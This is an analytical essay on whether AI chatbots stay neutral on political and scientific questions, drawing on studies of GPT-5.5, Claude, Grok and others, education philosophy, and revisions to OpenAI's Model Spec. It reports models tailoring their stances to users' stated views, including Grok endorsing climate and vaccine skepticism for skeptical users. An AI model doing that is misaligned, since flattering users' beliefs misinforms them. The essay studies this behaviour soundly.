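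On abortion, GPT-5.5 nearly always took a position, and its position moved toward the user's. On a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), its answers averaged 4.82 for strongly conservative users and 8.40 for strongly liberal users. User pressure can't fully explain why it took positions, because it also did so in 98 percent of its first answers to users who had revealed nothing, with an average of 6.79. These answers are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's instruction not to take a stance on such questions. Timoneda tested the model through the developer interface, though, and ChatGPT might behave differently.

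Claude was biased in which users it gave an opinion to. It gave strongly conservative users an opinion 35 percent of the time and everyone else about 3 percent. The opinions it gave those conservative users were a mix of liberal and conservative. DeepSeek seldom took a position, but when it did, its average position ranged from 0.09 for strongly conservative users to 8.21 for strongly liberal ones. DeepSeek and Mistral also began agreeing with users who were still describing their views, before the question came. A developer who checked only the final answer would have missed this early agreement.

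All six systems can take sides. They readily adopted the user's opinion of pineapple on pizza, so their restraint on abortion must come from training or instructions. They condemned the Nazi regime in every conversation, including one with a user who thought history had judged it too harshly.

On climate change, four systems gave strong skeptics and strong believers almost the same answer. Gemma kept to the consensus when it took a position, but it avoided taking one in more than 40 percent of its answers to skeptics. Grok's average score was 9.64 for users with no stated view and 6.78 for strong skeptics. In roughly a quarter of its answers to skeptics, Grok took their side outright and described the warming as mostly natural.

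Grok was also the only system whose answers on gun control varied with what the user had said about abortion. When strong opponents of abortion asked whether people should have free access to guns, Grok said "Yes" in 35 percent of the answers where it took a position. It never said this to supporters of abortion rights. The result is based on a few dozen answers, and the effect would not have been significant using one of the two judges' scores alone.

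These differences show that the way a question is classified affects whether the model takes a position, not just its tone. Claude took a position in every answer on climate change but in only 8 percent of its answers on abortion. If a developer misclassifies a question, or doesn't reclassify it when the issue changes, the model will tend to take a position where it should stay neutral, or stay neutral where it should take one.

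### Vaccine safety

Timoneda ran a separate test on vaccine safety, again with a target of 10 that the plan set in advance. This test is weaker evidence than the main study because only GPT-5.5 scored the 5,400 answers.

Five systems stayed close to the target for most users. Claude averaged 8.44 for users with no stated view, which is a little odd because it averaged at least 9.87 for every group that had stated one, including skeptics. Gemma again took no position with many skeptics, including in 47 percent of its answers to the strongest skeptics. Grok averaged 5.21 for strong skeptics and 3.71 for moderate ones, the largest departure from a settled answer in the study.

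By then the CDC had changed its web page on autism, and Republicans had much less confidence than Democrats in vaccine testing. Most of the systems still gave answers consistent with the research. That is encouraging, though the test covered vaccine safety in general and wasn't designed to show how a model responds when the CDC contradicts the research.

Timoneda also measured each system only once, so Grok's low score could be the result of a recent change, or Grok could have always answered that way. To show how partisan drift affects a model's answers, a researcher would have to follow one issue from before the parties divided until afterward, which Timoneda did not do for vaccines or any other topic.

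### Two versions of Grok

The study includes one comparison over time. Timoneda put the same abortion script to Grok 3 in February 2026 and to Grok 4.3 in July. The table gives the share of answers in which each version took a position, and the average of those answers.

| User | Grok 3: took a position (%) | Grok 3: average | Grok 4.3: took a position (%) | Grok 4.3: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
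| Strongly liberal | 23 | 9.24 | 29 | 4.41 |
| Moderately liberal | 29 | 5.05 | 15 | 5.05 |
| Undecided | 0 | none | 7 | 3.30 |
| Moderately conservative | 13 | 1.90 | 33 | 3.58 |
| Strongly conservative | 1 | 0.00 | 16 | 0.83 |

Grok 3 agreed with strong partisans on both sides, although it hardly ever gave strong conservatives an opinion. Grok 4.3 stopped agreeing with strong liberals, kept agreeing with strong conservatives, and answered conservatives much more often.

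An average score would have missed most of this. Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 each gave 750 answers. Grok 3 took a position in 100 of them, and Grok 4.3 in 150. If all the other answers count as a neutral 5, as they do in many bias tests, the overall averages are 5.10 and 4.72, and both versions look moderate. The average for only the answers that took a position fell from about 5.7 to 3.6. Even that figure doesn't show that strong liberals saw the largest change.

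The February conversations were not part of the preregistered plan, and some groups are tiny. Grok 3's average for strong conservatives comes from two answers. But the drop from 9.24 to 4.41 for strong liberals, based on 34 and 44 answers, is too large to dismiss.

The cause of the change is unknown. xAI, which makes Grok, may have rewritten the model's instructions, or the change may be a side effect of other training. The comparison therefore proves that the model changed, but not that it changed while its instructions stayed the same. The comparison was possible only because Timoneda had saved the earlier conversations, since Grok 3 can no longer be queried.

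### Neutrality in other languages and countries

Most of the changes described so far happened in the United States, but people all over the world use the same models. Republicans' answers to Pew surveys have no bearing on a German parent's question about school vaccine rules. If the developer starts treating that question as contested instead of settled for all users, the German parent will get an answer shaped by an American dispute.

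The Catalan questions in Timoneda's study show how much local knowledge neutrality can require. When Claude took a position for users who had revealed nothing, it mostly said that Spain should resolve the matter within its constitutional framework. Timoneda scored this as leaning toward Spanish unity, though to an outsider it sounds like a refusal to choose. The reason is presumably that the constitution doesn't provide for a region to leave.

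Language affects answers too. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) compared 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics. For each combination, the model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones. The researchers trained a simple program to tell the "for" and "against" passages apart, then used it to place the neutral passages on a line between them. If a model's neutral passages on immigration fall nearer to "for" in Thai than in English, what it presents as neutral depends on the language. The method doesn't need an outside definition of the political center, because it compares each model's neutral passages only with that model's own arguments.

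In the study, language explained about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model. The pattern was similar across models, so a company couldn't avoid it by switching to a competitor's model. No language leaned the same way on every topic. Language mattered most for democracy and gender and least for renewable energy.

These systematic differences made up only 12 percent of all the variation. The rest occurred within the same model, language and topic, mostly because of how the request was worded. Translation may also account for part of the language effect, since swapping one near-synonym for another moved the neutral point by 0.16 units, compared with 0.28 for changing the language and 0.09 for changing the model. A developer who asks each test question in only one way could therefore mistake an effect of wording for drift.

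Some slants appeared in every model. In a second test, a judge model compared the help each system gave to opposite sides of the same topic and rated 14.5 percent of the pairs unequal. The worst topics were gender, immigration and climate change, and the side in favor usually got more help. On climate change, the researchers had asked for arguments about environmental policies, so the strength of the science isn't a good reason for the difference.

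In disputes between countries, the user's language can affect which side a model supports. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models about 24 political issues, including the Aegean islands that Greece and Turkey dispute. Where the two sides spoke different languages, models tended to favor the side whose language the researchers used. Many prompts pushed models to choose by naming two countries and asking which was justified, so the results are weak evidence of how often models take sides in ordinary conversation. The comparison between languages is still informative because only the language of the question changed. Timoneda cites a 2025 study by Urman and Makhortykh that found a similar pattern in refusals. Google's chatbot refused 90 percent of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19 percent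 in English.

Models may adapt to local opinion without being instructed to. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, found that asking questions in a country's own language brought answers closer to that country's survey results in more than 82 percent of 240 comparisons. But language is a poor guide to location. A question in Spanish could come from Madrid, Mexico City or Miami, where political disputes differ.

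### Old pictures of public opinion

Under OpenAI's 2025 wording, the model should give each view attention partly according to its "level of acceptance", so it needs current information about public opinion. In 2023, a model relying on polls from 2019 would have underestimated opposition to school MMR requirements by almost half, even if it applied the rule perfectly.

Some evidence suggests that models' picture of public opinion is out of date. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to estimate how people in 40 countries would answer ten questions about values such as religion and obedience. They compared the estimates with the World Values Survey, which has repeated these questions for decades. When the prompt gave no year, the models placed countries roughly where recent surveys did,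 but tended to be several years behind the latest one. The models also rarely reproduced reversals, where a country moved one way and then back. This weakness is relevant here because American confidence in elections has reversed several times.

In *ChronoCulture*, Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026) examined 10,360 pairs of survey results, each with the same question in the same country in two different years. When the prompt gave no year, the six models' estimates were closest to the newest survey in 46 to 48 percent of cases. This may not be a clear sign that the estimates are out of date, because if a country has three surveys on record, picking one at random would give the newest only a third of the time.

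More worryingly, they also found that naming the year in the prompt improved some estimates and worsened about as many. Where opinion had shifted, the models' estimates for both years usually resembled the same survey. On questions about democracy, the models were roughly right about both years in 71 percent of cases where opinion had stayed stable, but only 17 percent where it had changed a lot. A developer therefore can't fix the problem just by telling the model today's date.

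More reassuringly, Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 matched the most recent of three rounds of the World Values Survey better than the earlier two. But they tested this only in countries whose opinions the models already matched well. The rounds are also several years apart, so a model could match the latest one best and still be a few years behind it.

None of these three studies measures differences between parties. A model could correctly estimate how many Americans support school vaccine requirements without correctly estimating how far apart the parties are. All three studies also depend on surveys that end by about 2023, before Kennedy took office and before the latest changes in confidence in elections. There is little direct evidence on whether current models' answers reflect how American partisan divisions have shifted.

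*Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) used daily predictions from nine model setups during the 2024 US presidential campaign. All nine overestimated how many people viewed Kamala Harris favorably, typically by 10 to 15 points compared with polls. Web access did not consistently help. The study doesn't show that the models were relying on old opinions, since a model can be wrong about a candidate for many reasons.

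Sanders, Ulinich and Schneier (2023), in *Demonstrations of the Potential of AI-based Political Issue Polling*, had a version of ChatGPT write letters and give ratings as Americans of different ages, races, genders and ideologies, then compared the ratings with a national survey. The model was good at predicting how liberals and conservatives differed on familiar issues such as abortion bans. But its training data ended in September 2021, five months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. When the researchers asked about American involvement in that war, the model applied the usual ideological divide to an issue it had no data on. That model is long out of date, but a newer one could make the same mistake with any dispute that began after its training.

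## Should the rules follow the evidence or public disagreement?

An outdated picture of public opinion causes wrong answers only if the model's rules make public opinion relevant. A developer could try to keep the picture current or decide that opinion should not affect how the model classifies a question. Philosophers of education have argued over a similar choice since the 1970s, because teachers also have to decide which questions to answer and which to leave open.

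*When to Teach for Belief* (Tillson, 2017) distinguishes directive teaching, which aims to persuade pupils that a claim is true or false, from non-directive teaching, which aims only to help them understand it. Specifications make much the same distinction between settled and contested questions.

The comparison with teachers has limits. Pupils have to attend class and can lose marks for disagreeing, while most chatbot users are adults who chose to ask. Teachers may also have less influence than people assume. Diana Hess, who studied 21 high school teachers, told the education magazine Kappan that she saw no evidence of students adopting the views their teachers shared. But *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which politically biased models shifted users' opinions. A developer therefore has at least as much reason as a teacher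 to keep the model's opinions out of open questions, though it is harder to say which questions are open.

### The epistemic criterion

In 1971 Charles Bailey proposed that teachers should treat an issue as controversial whenever a number of people disagree about it. Robert Dearden rejected this ten years later. *Criteria for Controversy* (Anders and Shudak, 2016) recounts his objection that children argue about the capitals of countries although any atlas has the answer. He also thought Bailey's rule would reduce truth to whatever some group believes. In 2014 a California school asked eighth graders to examine whether the Holocaust had happened or was propaganda. Bailey's rule would allow this assignment simply because Holocaust deniers exist, as Bertucio (2016) notes in *Alasdair MacIntyre and Contemporary Capacity for the Epistemic Criterion*.

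Dearden's alternative was the epistemic criterion, under which a question is controversial only if people can reasonably hold opposing views on it. By "reason" he meant the knowledge and standards of proof developed so far, so a question's status can change, as it did when people could no longer reasonably disagree about the far side of the moon. Even a specification that matches the evidence when it is written can therefore go out of date.

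Michael Hand gave the criterion its best-known defense in 2008. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. The central aim of education is to make pupils able and inclined to think and act rationally.
2. A rational person accepts a claim if the evidence for it is good enough, and not otherwise.
3. A teacher who stays neutral whenever people disagree implies that agreement, not evidence, is what justifies belief.
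4. Teachers should therefore leave a question open only when the evidence and arguments leave it open.

Bryan Warnick and Spencer Smith deny the third premise. When a math teacher withholds an answer, pupils assume the teacher wants them to work it out, not that there is no answer. Tillson accepts this reply, which is a good one for classrooms but doesn't help a chatbot much. A parent who asks whether vaccines cause autism is not doing an exercise, and will probably take "there are several views" as a description of the research.

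Hand also argues that a teacher can persuade pupils of an unproven claim only by non-rational means, which amounts to indoctrination. Tillson disagrees, arguing that a teacher can give good reasons for a view that other reasonable people reject. He still thinks teachers shouldn't promote such views as fact, because pupils would become too confident in them. For instance, a teacher shouldn't express as much certainty that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs as that dinosaurs existed.

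Tillson's own argument depends on what happens to people who are wrong:

1. False beliefs on some subjects, such as whether smoking causes cancer, do serious harm.
2. People who know the truth about such a subject have a duty to volunteer it.
3. Most people can't assess the evidence themselves, so agreement among the relevant experts is their best guide.
4. Where a mistake would be costly, teachers should therefore teach what the experts agree on as true, and leave open what reasonable people can still dispute.

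To support the second premise, Tillson imagines a doctor who never warned a heavy smoker about cancer and explains, "You never asked." This argument suits chatbots better than Hand's does, because training people's reasoning isn't a chatbot's main purpose, but its bad health information can hurt a child. One of Tillson's examples is vaccines and autism. He adds that a teacher who just raises the question can create doubt in pupils who had none.

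In *The Epistemic Criterion*, Cooling (2014) argues that Hand overestimates how often reason settles a question. *Revisited* (Hand, 2026) surveys the objections made since 2008 and still defends the criterion.

### The political criterion

Under the political criterion, a question is open if the public is divided on it, whatever the evidence. Hand uses the term more narrowly, to mean that a moral question is open unless the public values of a liberal democracy imply an answer. Anders and Shudak use divorce to show the weakness of that version. Public values once implied that divorce was wrong, later gave no clear answer, and now imply that it is acceptable. A teacher who followed them would have confidently taught opposite answers to different generations.

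Hess and Paula McAvoy offer a better version in their book *The Political Classroom*. *Engaging controversy in the classroom* (2021), a teacher's summary of their chapter on the subject, says that they favor treating an issue as open if it has "traction in the public sphere". They look for it on ballots and in courts, party platforms, legislatures and political movements. Their reasoning is roughly as follows:

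1. In a democracy, citizens have to decide together how to live.
2. Pupils can prepare for this only by discussing questions that citizens are really deciding, and by reaching their own conclusions.
3. A teacher who steers them to one answer on such a question takes the decision away from them.
4. Teachers should therefore treat live political questions as open.

The second premise is mainly about schools, but the third applies even more strongly to chatbots. Few people would want one company to nudge hundreds of millions of users toward its preferred level of immigration.

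The political philosophers Matthew Clayton and David Stevens hold that both the content of public schooling and the justification for it must be acceptable to all politically reasonable people. Tillson (2023) replies in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling* that schools should encourage confidence in a claim in proportion to the evidence for it. If masks reduce the spread of airborne viruses and children would suffer from not knowing this, schools have a reason to teach it, even if some parents object.

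Hess doesn't apply the political test to facts. She told Kappan that whether the climate is warming and whether humans are causing it are empirical questions with known answers, while what to do about it is an open policy question. The teacher who summarized the book is less sure that empirical and policy questions can be kept separate. He argues that if enough people to win an election reject a finding, the question is politically open, however conclusive the evidence.

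He is right that such a question is politically important, but it can still have an answer. Emily Robertson, another philosopher of education, has a separate category for disagreements between experts and a large part of the public, according to the U.S. Intellectual History Blog. The question of whether vaccines cause autism belongs there. A model can say that many people believe in a link, explain why, and still say that large studies haven't found one.

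Hess and McAvoy also describe issues "in the tip", which are moving from open to settled or back. Same-sex marriage was one of these when their book came out. Several teachers in their study wanted to treat it as closed and compared opposing it to racism. Bertucio observes that opponents would see closing the question as another attack in an ongoing fight. A developer has the same problem in reverse with school vaccine requirements. If it starts presenting both sides, some users will think it has surrendered to one party, and if it keeps endorsing the requirements, others will think it belongs to the other party. Hess and McAvoy rely on each teacher's judgment here. A developer's decision applies to every conversation at once, so it needs a procedure as well as judgment.

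### How a party could change the answer

Under a political criterion, a model stops answering a question directly once enough people disagree about the answer, whatever the evidence. A party can therefore change a chatbot's answer just by disputing it. A party benefits when chatbots stop stating a fact that embarrasses it, and disputing the fact is easy and requires no evidence, so the criterion gives the party an incentive to dispute it.

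Suppose a developer treats any claim with a partisan gap above 20 points as contested, and 80 percent of each party accepts some finding. Party B's leaders then attack the finding, and acceptance among their supporters falls to 55 percent. The gap is now 25 points, so the model starts giving both sides, even though nobody has done any new research. Party A could even help its opponents by rallying to the finding, since that would widen the gap further.

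Political strategists knew that doubt could be useful long before chatbots. In a 2002 memo on global warming, the pollster Frank Luntz advised Republicans to "make the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue in the debate". He warned that opinion would shift if the public came to think the science was settled.

The objection doesn't depend on anyone's motive, so it applies even if no party would reject a finding merely to influence chatbots. Trump had plenty of other reasons to dispute the 2020 result, and under a strict political criterion, a question with a clear answer would still have counted as contested. Requiring a dispute to last for several years before it counts would filter out the brief swings in trust that follow each election, but not the belief that the 2020 election was stolen.

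The political test works much better when restricted to policy questions. If a party campaigns to end school vaccine requirements, those requirements become a live political question, and the model should present both sides. The party has changed how the model should answer by doing what parties are supposed to do, without changing how vaccines affect children.

A political criterion has the opposite fault in countries that punish dissent. If nobody dares to dispute the official account of a massacre or a war, the question looks settled. An epistemic criterion avoids this fault because it depends on the evidence rather than on whether people disagree in public.

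### What false balance did to climate coverage

For years, journalists used something close to a political criterion. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined 636 articles on global warming published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53 percent gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that natural changes explained it. By the later part of that period, most climate scientists had concluded that human activity was a major cause. Reporters had followed their profession's rule of quoting both sides, and their coverage misrepresented the science as a result.

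Experiments suggest that giving both sides equal coverage when most experts agree misleads people about what experts think. Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke (2013) found that readers of a news article presenting both sides of the claim that vaccines cause autism were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism, and more likely to think experts were divided, than readers of an article presenting only the evidence against a link. In 2016 the psychologist Derek Koehler told people exactly how many economists took each side of various questions. People who also read a comment from one economist on each side saw less agreement among the experts, despite having the same numbers. Koehler's result suggests that having a chatbot add "most experts disagree" may not be enough to prevent false balance if the rest of its answer gives the two sides equal space.

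The BBC has a legal duty to be impartial and took a long time to work out what this meant for climate change. In 2011 a review by the geneticist Steve Jones found that the BBC gave too much attention to marginal opinions on science. In 2017 Nigel Lawson, a former British finance minister, falsely said in a BBC radio interview that average world temperatures had fallen slightly over the previous decade, and the presenter didn't challenge him. The regulator found that the program had broken broadcasting rules.

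In September 2018 the BBC told its journalists that they didn't need to include outright deniers of climate change to be impartial, any more than they needed someone to deny the score of a football match. It still allowed skeptics to take part in debates about how fast the climate will change or what governments should do, provided that journalists challenged them. In effect, the BBC applied an epistemic criterion to the basic science and a political criterion to policy.

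False balance has since become less common in newspapers. Lucy McAllister and colleagues (2021) studied nearly 5,000 articles published in five countries from 2005 to 2019 and judged about 90 percent of them accurate on the human causes of climate change. But the parties in the United States remained far apart over climate change, so a developer should not expect accurate answers to end a partisan dispute.

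The referee comparison also assumes that everyone knows who the referee is. American vaccine policy has lacked that since 2025.

### Who decides what the evidence shows

Critics of the epistemic criterion say that expert bodies make mistakes. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents not to give peanuts to children at high risk of allergies until age three. It withdrew the advice in 2008 for lack of evidence. In 2015 a trial with 640 high-risk infants found that eating peanuts early cut the rate of peanut allergy by about 80 percent. A chatbot that repeated the academy's advice in 2005 would have made some children more likely to develop a peanut allergy.

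This counts strongly against deferring to a single body, but less against following the evidence. The evidence for avoiding peanuts was always weak, and a model could have identified this from the studies. Facebook made a similar mistake when it banned claims that COVID-19 was man-made, because it treated health authorities' opinion as proof. A specification should therefore distinguish "experts recommend this" from "good studies show this". Often both are true, but in 2000 experts recommended avoiding peanuts without good studies to support the advice.

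Expert bodies also mix findings with values. Researchers can use a trial to estimate how many hospital stays a meningitis vaccine prevents, but whether to recommend it for every child also depends on its cost, how rare the disease is, and how much trouble another injection is worth. British officials weigh a vaccine's cost against its health benefits before adding it to the national program. Officials in two countries can therefore agree on every study and still recommend different vaccines. A model can state the finding as fact and attribute the recommendation to whoever made it.

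A harder criticism is that someone must decide who counts as an expert. Dearden himself wrote that serious people might disagree about whether a question is controversial, and he asked whether the answer would then depend on "who is finally in a position to enforce his view". David Archard made the related point that sincere people can disagree forever about which reasons are good. Hand answered that conscientious people have reached agreement on most important questions. Bertucio doubts this is true of abortion, euthanasia or war, and concludes that in practice the majority of educators, or the loudest of them, will decide what is controversial. If he is right, the epistemic criterion becomes a political one, decided by very few people.

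Bertucio's argument is persuasive for moral questions, where a model should usually present several positions anyway. It is much weaker for factual ones, and he accepts that the criterion causes fewer problems in science. Anders and Shudak propose that a question is controversial if the authorities who study it can't agree. With this test, a developer at least knows whom to ask, but it works only for questions within those authorities' field. Epidemiologists, for example, have no special authority on how much parental choice is worth.

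Independence is a better sign of reliability than an official title. Suppose three research groups each have a 90 percent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and both answers seemed equally likely beforehand. If the groups work independently and all agree, the chance that they are right is about 99.9 percent. If two of them copied the third, it is still 90 percent. When dozens of states adopted the federal committee's vaccine recommendations, they added little evidence that the recommendations were sound. Researchers in several countries, who were not all appointed by the same politician, added a great deal of evidence when they found no link between MMR and autism in their own data.

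A correct answer may fail to persuade people who distrust its source. This is a real drawback, but changing the answer would not help them. The model can cite accurate sources that the user is more likely to trust, such as the report by eight conservatives on the 2020 fraud claims. It can also describe what a study did without naming the agency that promoted it.

Some moral questions have settled answers too. Hand argues in *Moral education and the justification of basic moral standards* that reasonable people disagree about much of morality, but that a few basic standards are justified well enough to teach. This supports OpenAI's exception for slavery and genocide. On most other moral questions, a developer has to rely on something closer to Hess and McAvoy's test.

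### Is neutrality possible at all?

Fisher and colleagues argue that no rule can make a model politically neutral. Whatever a model does with a political topic favors somebody. This is obvious when it takes a side, but a midpoint between left and right is also a political position, and saying nothing helps whichever side is already stronger. The ideal of neutrality itself depends on values such as tolerance, which not everyone shares. Models also learn from biased human writing and ratings, and because their answers vary at random, even a model that is neutral on average will sometimes give slanted answers.

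They follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, and they suggest eight ways developers can approximate it. Four of these apply to a single answer. The table shows how each of the four might work if someone asks, "Should schools require the MMR vaccine?"

| Technique | What the model does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declines to discuss the question | The user gets no help |
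| Avoidance | Explains which diseases the vaccine prevents | The user may be frustrated, or detect a hidden opinion |
| Reasonable pluralism | Gives the main arguments for and against | Someone has to decide which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | Gives an opinion and labels it as biased | The opinion can still influence the user |

Reasonable pluralism comes closest to OpenAI's rule for contested questions. Fisher and colleagues warn that it can turn into false balance.

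Other techniques apply to the whole system. Uniform neutrality means that the model should answer a question in about the same way whoever the user is, so people in Texas and Vermont should get similar answers about measles. Under reflective neutrality, the model instead adopts each user's own slant. That might be harmless for pizza toppings, but with vaccines the model would reassure people who already trust them and frighten people who don't. A developer can also publish its model's known biases, or hope that many differently biased models will balance one another.

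Fisher and colleagues admit that some narrower forms of neutrality may be possible. For example, a developer could avoid justifying its rules by any one idea of the good life, provided it accepts that this policy depends on tolerance. Their argument is also weaker against a rule that aims for neutral methods rather than neutral effects. Saying "Biden won in 2020" helps one party more than the other, but a model doesn't take a side by saying it if it would have applied the same standard of evidence to a Trump victory. Even though perfect neutrality is impossible, some answers can be less biased than others.

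They also suggest choosing a technique with a decision tree, a fixed series of questions about the user's request. The tree works for "Where can I vote?", but they concede that "Is climate change caused by human activity?" is difficult because people will interpret the tree's questions differently. Evidence and public opinion give different results in cases like this, so the developer still has to choose between them.

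The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, on 48 questions about universal human rights that they wanted it to answer directly. It gave several viewpoints in response to 68.8 percent of them. The model is long out of date, but newer models could easily make the same mistake, because presenting several viewpoints is appropriate for questions about tax policy but not for the question of whether torture is wrong.

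### One question, answered both ways

Suppose a parent in December 2026 asks, "Should I follow the current federal vaccine schedule?" A strict political criterion would treat the question as contested, so the model would describe the CDC's official schedule, the President's shorter list and the AAP's recommendations without saying which is better supported. The parent probably asked because people disagree, and this answer would only describe that disagreement.

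A developer might instead apply the epistemic criterion by telling the model to follow the CDC. That model would have switched to the shorter schedule in January and back again in March, although the evidence was the same throughout. Following the research directly, and keeping the policy question separate, gives a more useful answer:

> The CDC's official schedule is a safe choice for most healthy children. Sore arms and mild fevers are common, but serious reactions are rare, and large studies have found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism. Researchers have studied individual vaccines more thoroughly than the schedule as a whole. In August, President Trump recommended a shorter list, which leaves out routine vaccines against rotavirus, flu and several other diseases. The administration says that the United States recommended more vaccines than similar countries and that a shorter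 list will rebuild trust. It had no new evidence that the vaccines it dropped are unsafe. The American Academy of Pediatrics still recommends a longer list. Your child's doctor can tell you whether an allergy or immune problem changes this advice. You may also want to ask about COVID-19 shots, because countries differ more on those for healthy children. Your state decides which vaccines schools require. Whether it should require them is a separate question, and people disagree about how to weigh parents' choice against protecting other children.

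The public dispute affects what this answer mentions, but not its claims about safety. The answer brings up the President's list only because of the dispute. The sentence about the schedule as a whole reflects a 2013 review by the Institute of Medicine, which found no significant evidence that the schedule was unsafe but noted that few studies had examined the entire schedule. Critics often raise this gap, so a model that left it out would seem to be hiding something.

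The answer doesn't mention the court ruling. Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026) describes the lawsuit as a challenge under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions. The judge ruled on how officials had changed the schedule, so the ruling isn't evidence that any vaccine is safe. A model should explain the ruling if the parent asks which list is official.

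The parent might next ask about spacing out the shots. Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule* reports that the President's order also recommends this. The model should say that research hasn't shown spacing to be safer and that spacing leaves a child unprotected for longer. If the parent asks why Denmark manages with fewer vaccines, the answer is less one-sided. Techdirt, which is openly hostile to Kennedy, cites a Danish official who pointed to Denmark's free health care, its high trust in government, and its lower rates of serious illness from the diseases it doesn't vaccinate against. Those are reasons for countries to choose different schedules, and they don't show that the Danish schedule is wrong for Denmark.

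Some of Trump's supporters will still object that the answer begins by endorsing the list he wants to replace. The developer can check for bias by changing the names. If a Democratic president had shortened the list on the same evidence, the model should give the same answer.

### Where this approach fails

Following the evidence depends on the evidence staying the same long enough for the model to learn it. In August 1998 the Food and Drug Administration licensed RotaShield, the first rotavirus vaccine, and it soon joined the routine schedule. In July 1999 the CDC told doctors to stop using it after reports of a dangerous bowel obstruction, which later estimates put at about one extra case per 10,000 infants. A model's confident answer in June 1999 that the vaccine was safe would have matched the best published evidence and been wrong. Today's rotavirus vaccines are different products with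 a much longer record. But a newly approved vaccine could also have a risk that the early evidence missed, so a model's answer should include how long people have used the product and when the model's information ends.

Tillson's idea that confidence should be proportional to the evidence helps here, because it allows degrees between "settled" and "contested". For example, a model's answer could be that early results look good but the trials were too small to detect very rare harms. Such answers are harder to grade, because two graders will usually agree on whether an answer took a position but may not agree on whether it expressed 80 or 95 percent confidence.

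The word "safe" also contains a value judgment. A severe allergic reaction follows roughly one vaccine dose in a million, and most people would call that safe, but no study can determine how much risk a parent should accept. Giving the number helps when researchers have one.

A government can also cancel studies or stop tracking side effects, and a model may then keep describing a question as settled based on old data. The epistemic criterion can't fix that, and it gives a party that dislikes a finding a reason to cut off the research, just as the political criterion gives it a reason to start a public argument. Cutting off research is slower and harder than starting an argument, particularly when other countries continue the research.

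## How have AI developers changed their rules on political topics, and under what pressure?

OpenAI's rules have required objectivity since the first Model Spec in May 2024, six months before Donald Trump won a second term. The company has since revised how its models should handle sensitive subjects and users who are wrong about the facts. Anyone can follow most of these revisions because OpenAI dates each version and now keeps the text in a public repository, as it announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). xAI changed Grok's political instructions several times in 2025 without announcing the changes, and users found out from Grok's strange answers.

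The table lists the main versions of the Model Spec. *SpecEval* also records one from April 2025.

| Version | Main subject | Effect on political and factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| May 8, 2024 | First draft | Objectivity by default; "Don't try to change anyone's mind" |
| February 12, 2025 | "Intellectual freedom" | New rule that no topic is off limits |
| September 12, 2025 | AI agents, levels of authority | Unspecified improvements based on public input |
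| October 27, 2025 | Mental health, conflicting instructions | None announced |
| December 18, 2025 | Users under 18 | None announced |
| August 18, 2026 | Teenagers, limits of the models | Clearer handling of false or unsupported premises |
| October 29, 2026 | Reorganization around five values | Little change in substance, in Mowshowitz's view |

### What OpenAI changed

The 2024 draft of OpenAI's *Model Spec* said the model "should not have personal opinions or an agenda to change the user's perspective". The model had to describe the significant views on a subject, but the passage did not address refusing to discuss it. The February 2025 version added the rule "No topic is off limits". By October 2025, the *Model Spec* (2025) said that refusing to discuss a polarizing event "is itself a form of agenda", and gave the example of a model that won't talk about Tiananmen Square. A chatbot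 that refused to name the winner of the 2020 election, as Gemini and Copilot did, would break this rule.

OpenAI also stopped applying one rule to every topic with multiple viewpoints. Under the 2024 passage, the same instruction covered the shape of the Earth and the ethics of euthanasia. The October 2025 text treats factual questions, moral questions and violations of fundamental rights separately. This is an improvement because the rule itself now makes clear that some disputes have answers.

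OpenAI also made a change in the opposite direction. In 2024 it warned the model against giving too much weight to "opinions that lack substantial backing", but the October 2025 passage omits that warning and mentions acceptance and evidence together. This may be only an edit, since the newer text also tells the model to emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support. The older wording was also unclear. Mowshowitz quoted it in *On OpenAI's Model Spec* and suspected that popular opinion would decide how much attention a view received. OpenAI had predicted that the objectivity principle would be "the most contentious and challenging to implement".

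The treatment of false beliefs has changed the most. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) included a sample conversation with a user who thinks the Earth is flat. The model first mentions the scientific consensus, and when the user insists, the approved reply is "Everyone's entitled to their own beliefs, and I'm not here to persuade you!" OpenAI preferred this to a reply that called the belief a misconception. A model trained on this example might have given the same answer to a parent who insisted that the MMR vaccine causes autism. OpenAI seems to have seen the problem, because it asked for feedback on how to avoid reinforcing misinformation.

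By October 2025, OpenAI wanted its model to be a "firm sounding board" that would respectfully disagree with users. The model still shouldn't try to persuade anyone on political topics, so it can correct a user once and then drop the matter. The August 2026 revision covered false premises in more detail, though OpenAI announced the change in a single clause and gave no reason for it.

Smaller additions between February and October 2025 included rules against blanket condemnation and against biased third-party customization, and an instruction to give proper context for less mainstream cultures and religions. At least one of these probably came from a public consultation.

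In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of several prompts. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec. The people and the model agreed about 80 percent of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI promised to put some changes into the next version of the Model Spec, which came out 16 days later.

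If participants disliked answers that scolded believers in pseudoscience, it would be sensible to soften the tone without changing the facts. But the method could also let public opinion affect what the model treats as true. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, all could read English, and OpenAI had chosen the prompts. The company admitted that people judging single answers might not consider wider dangers such as large-scale political persuasion.

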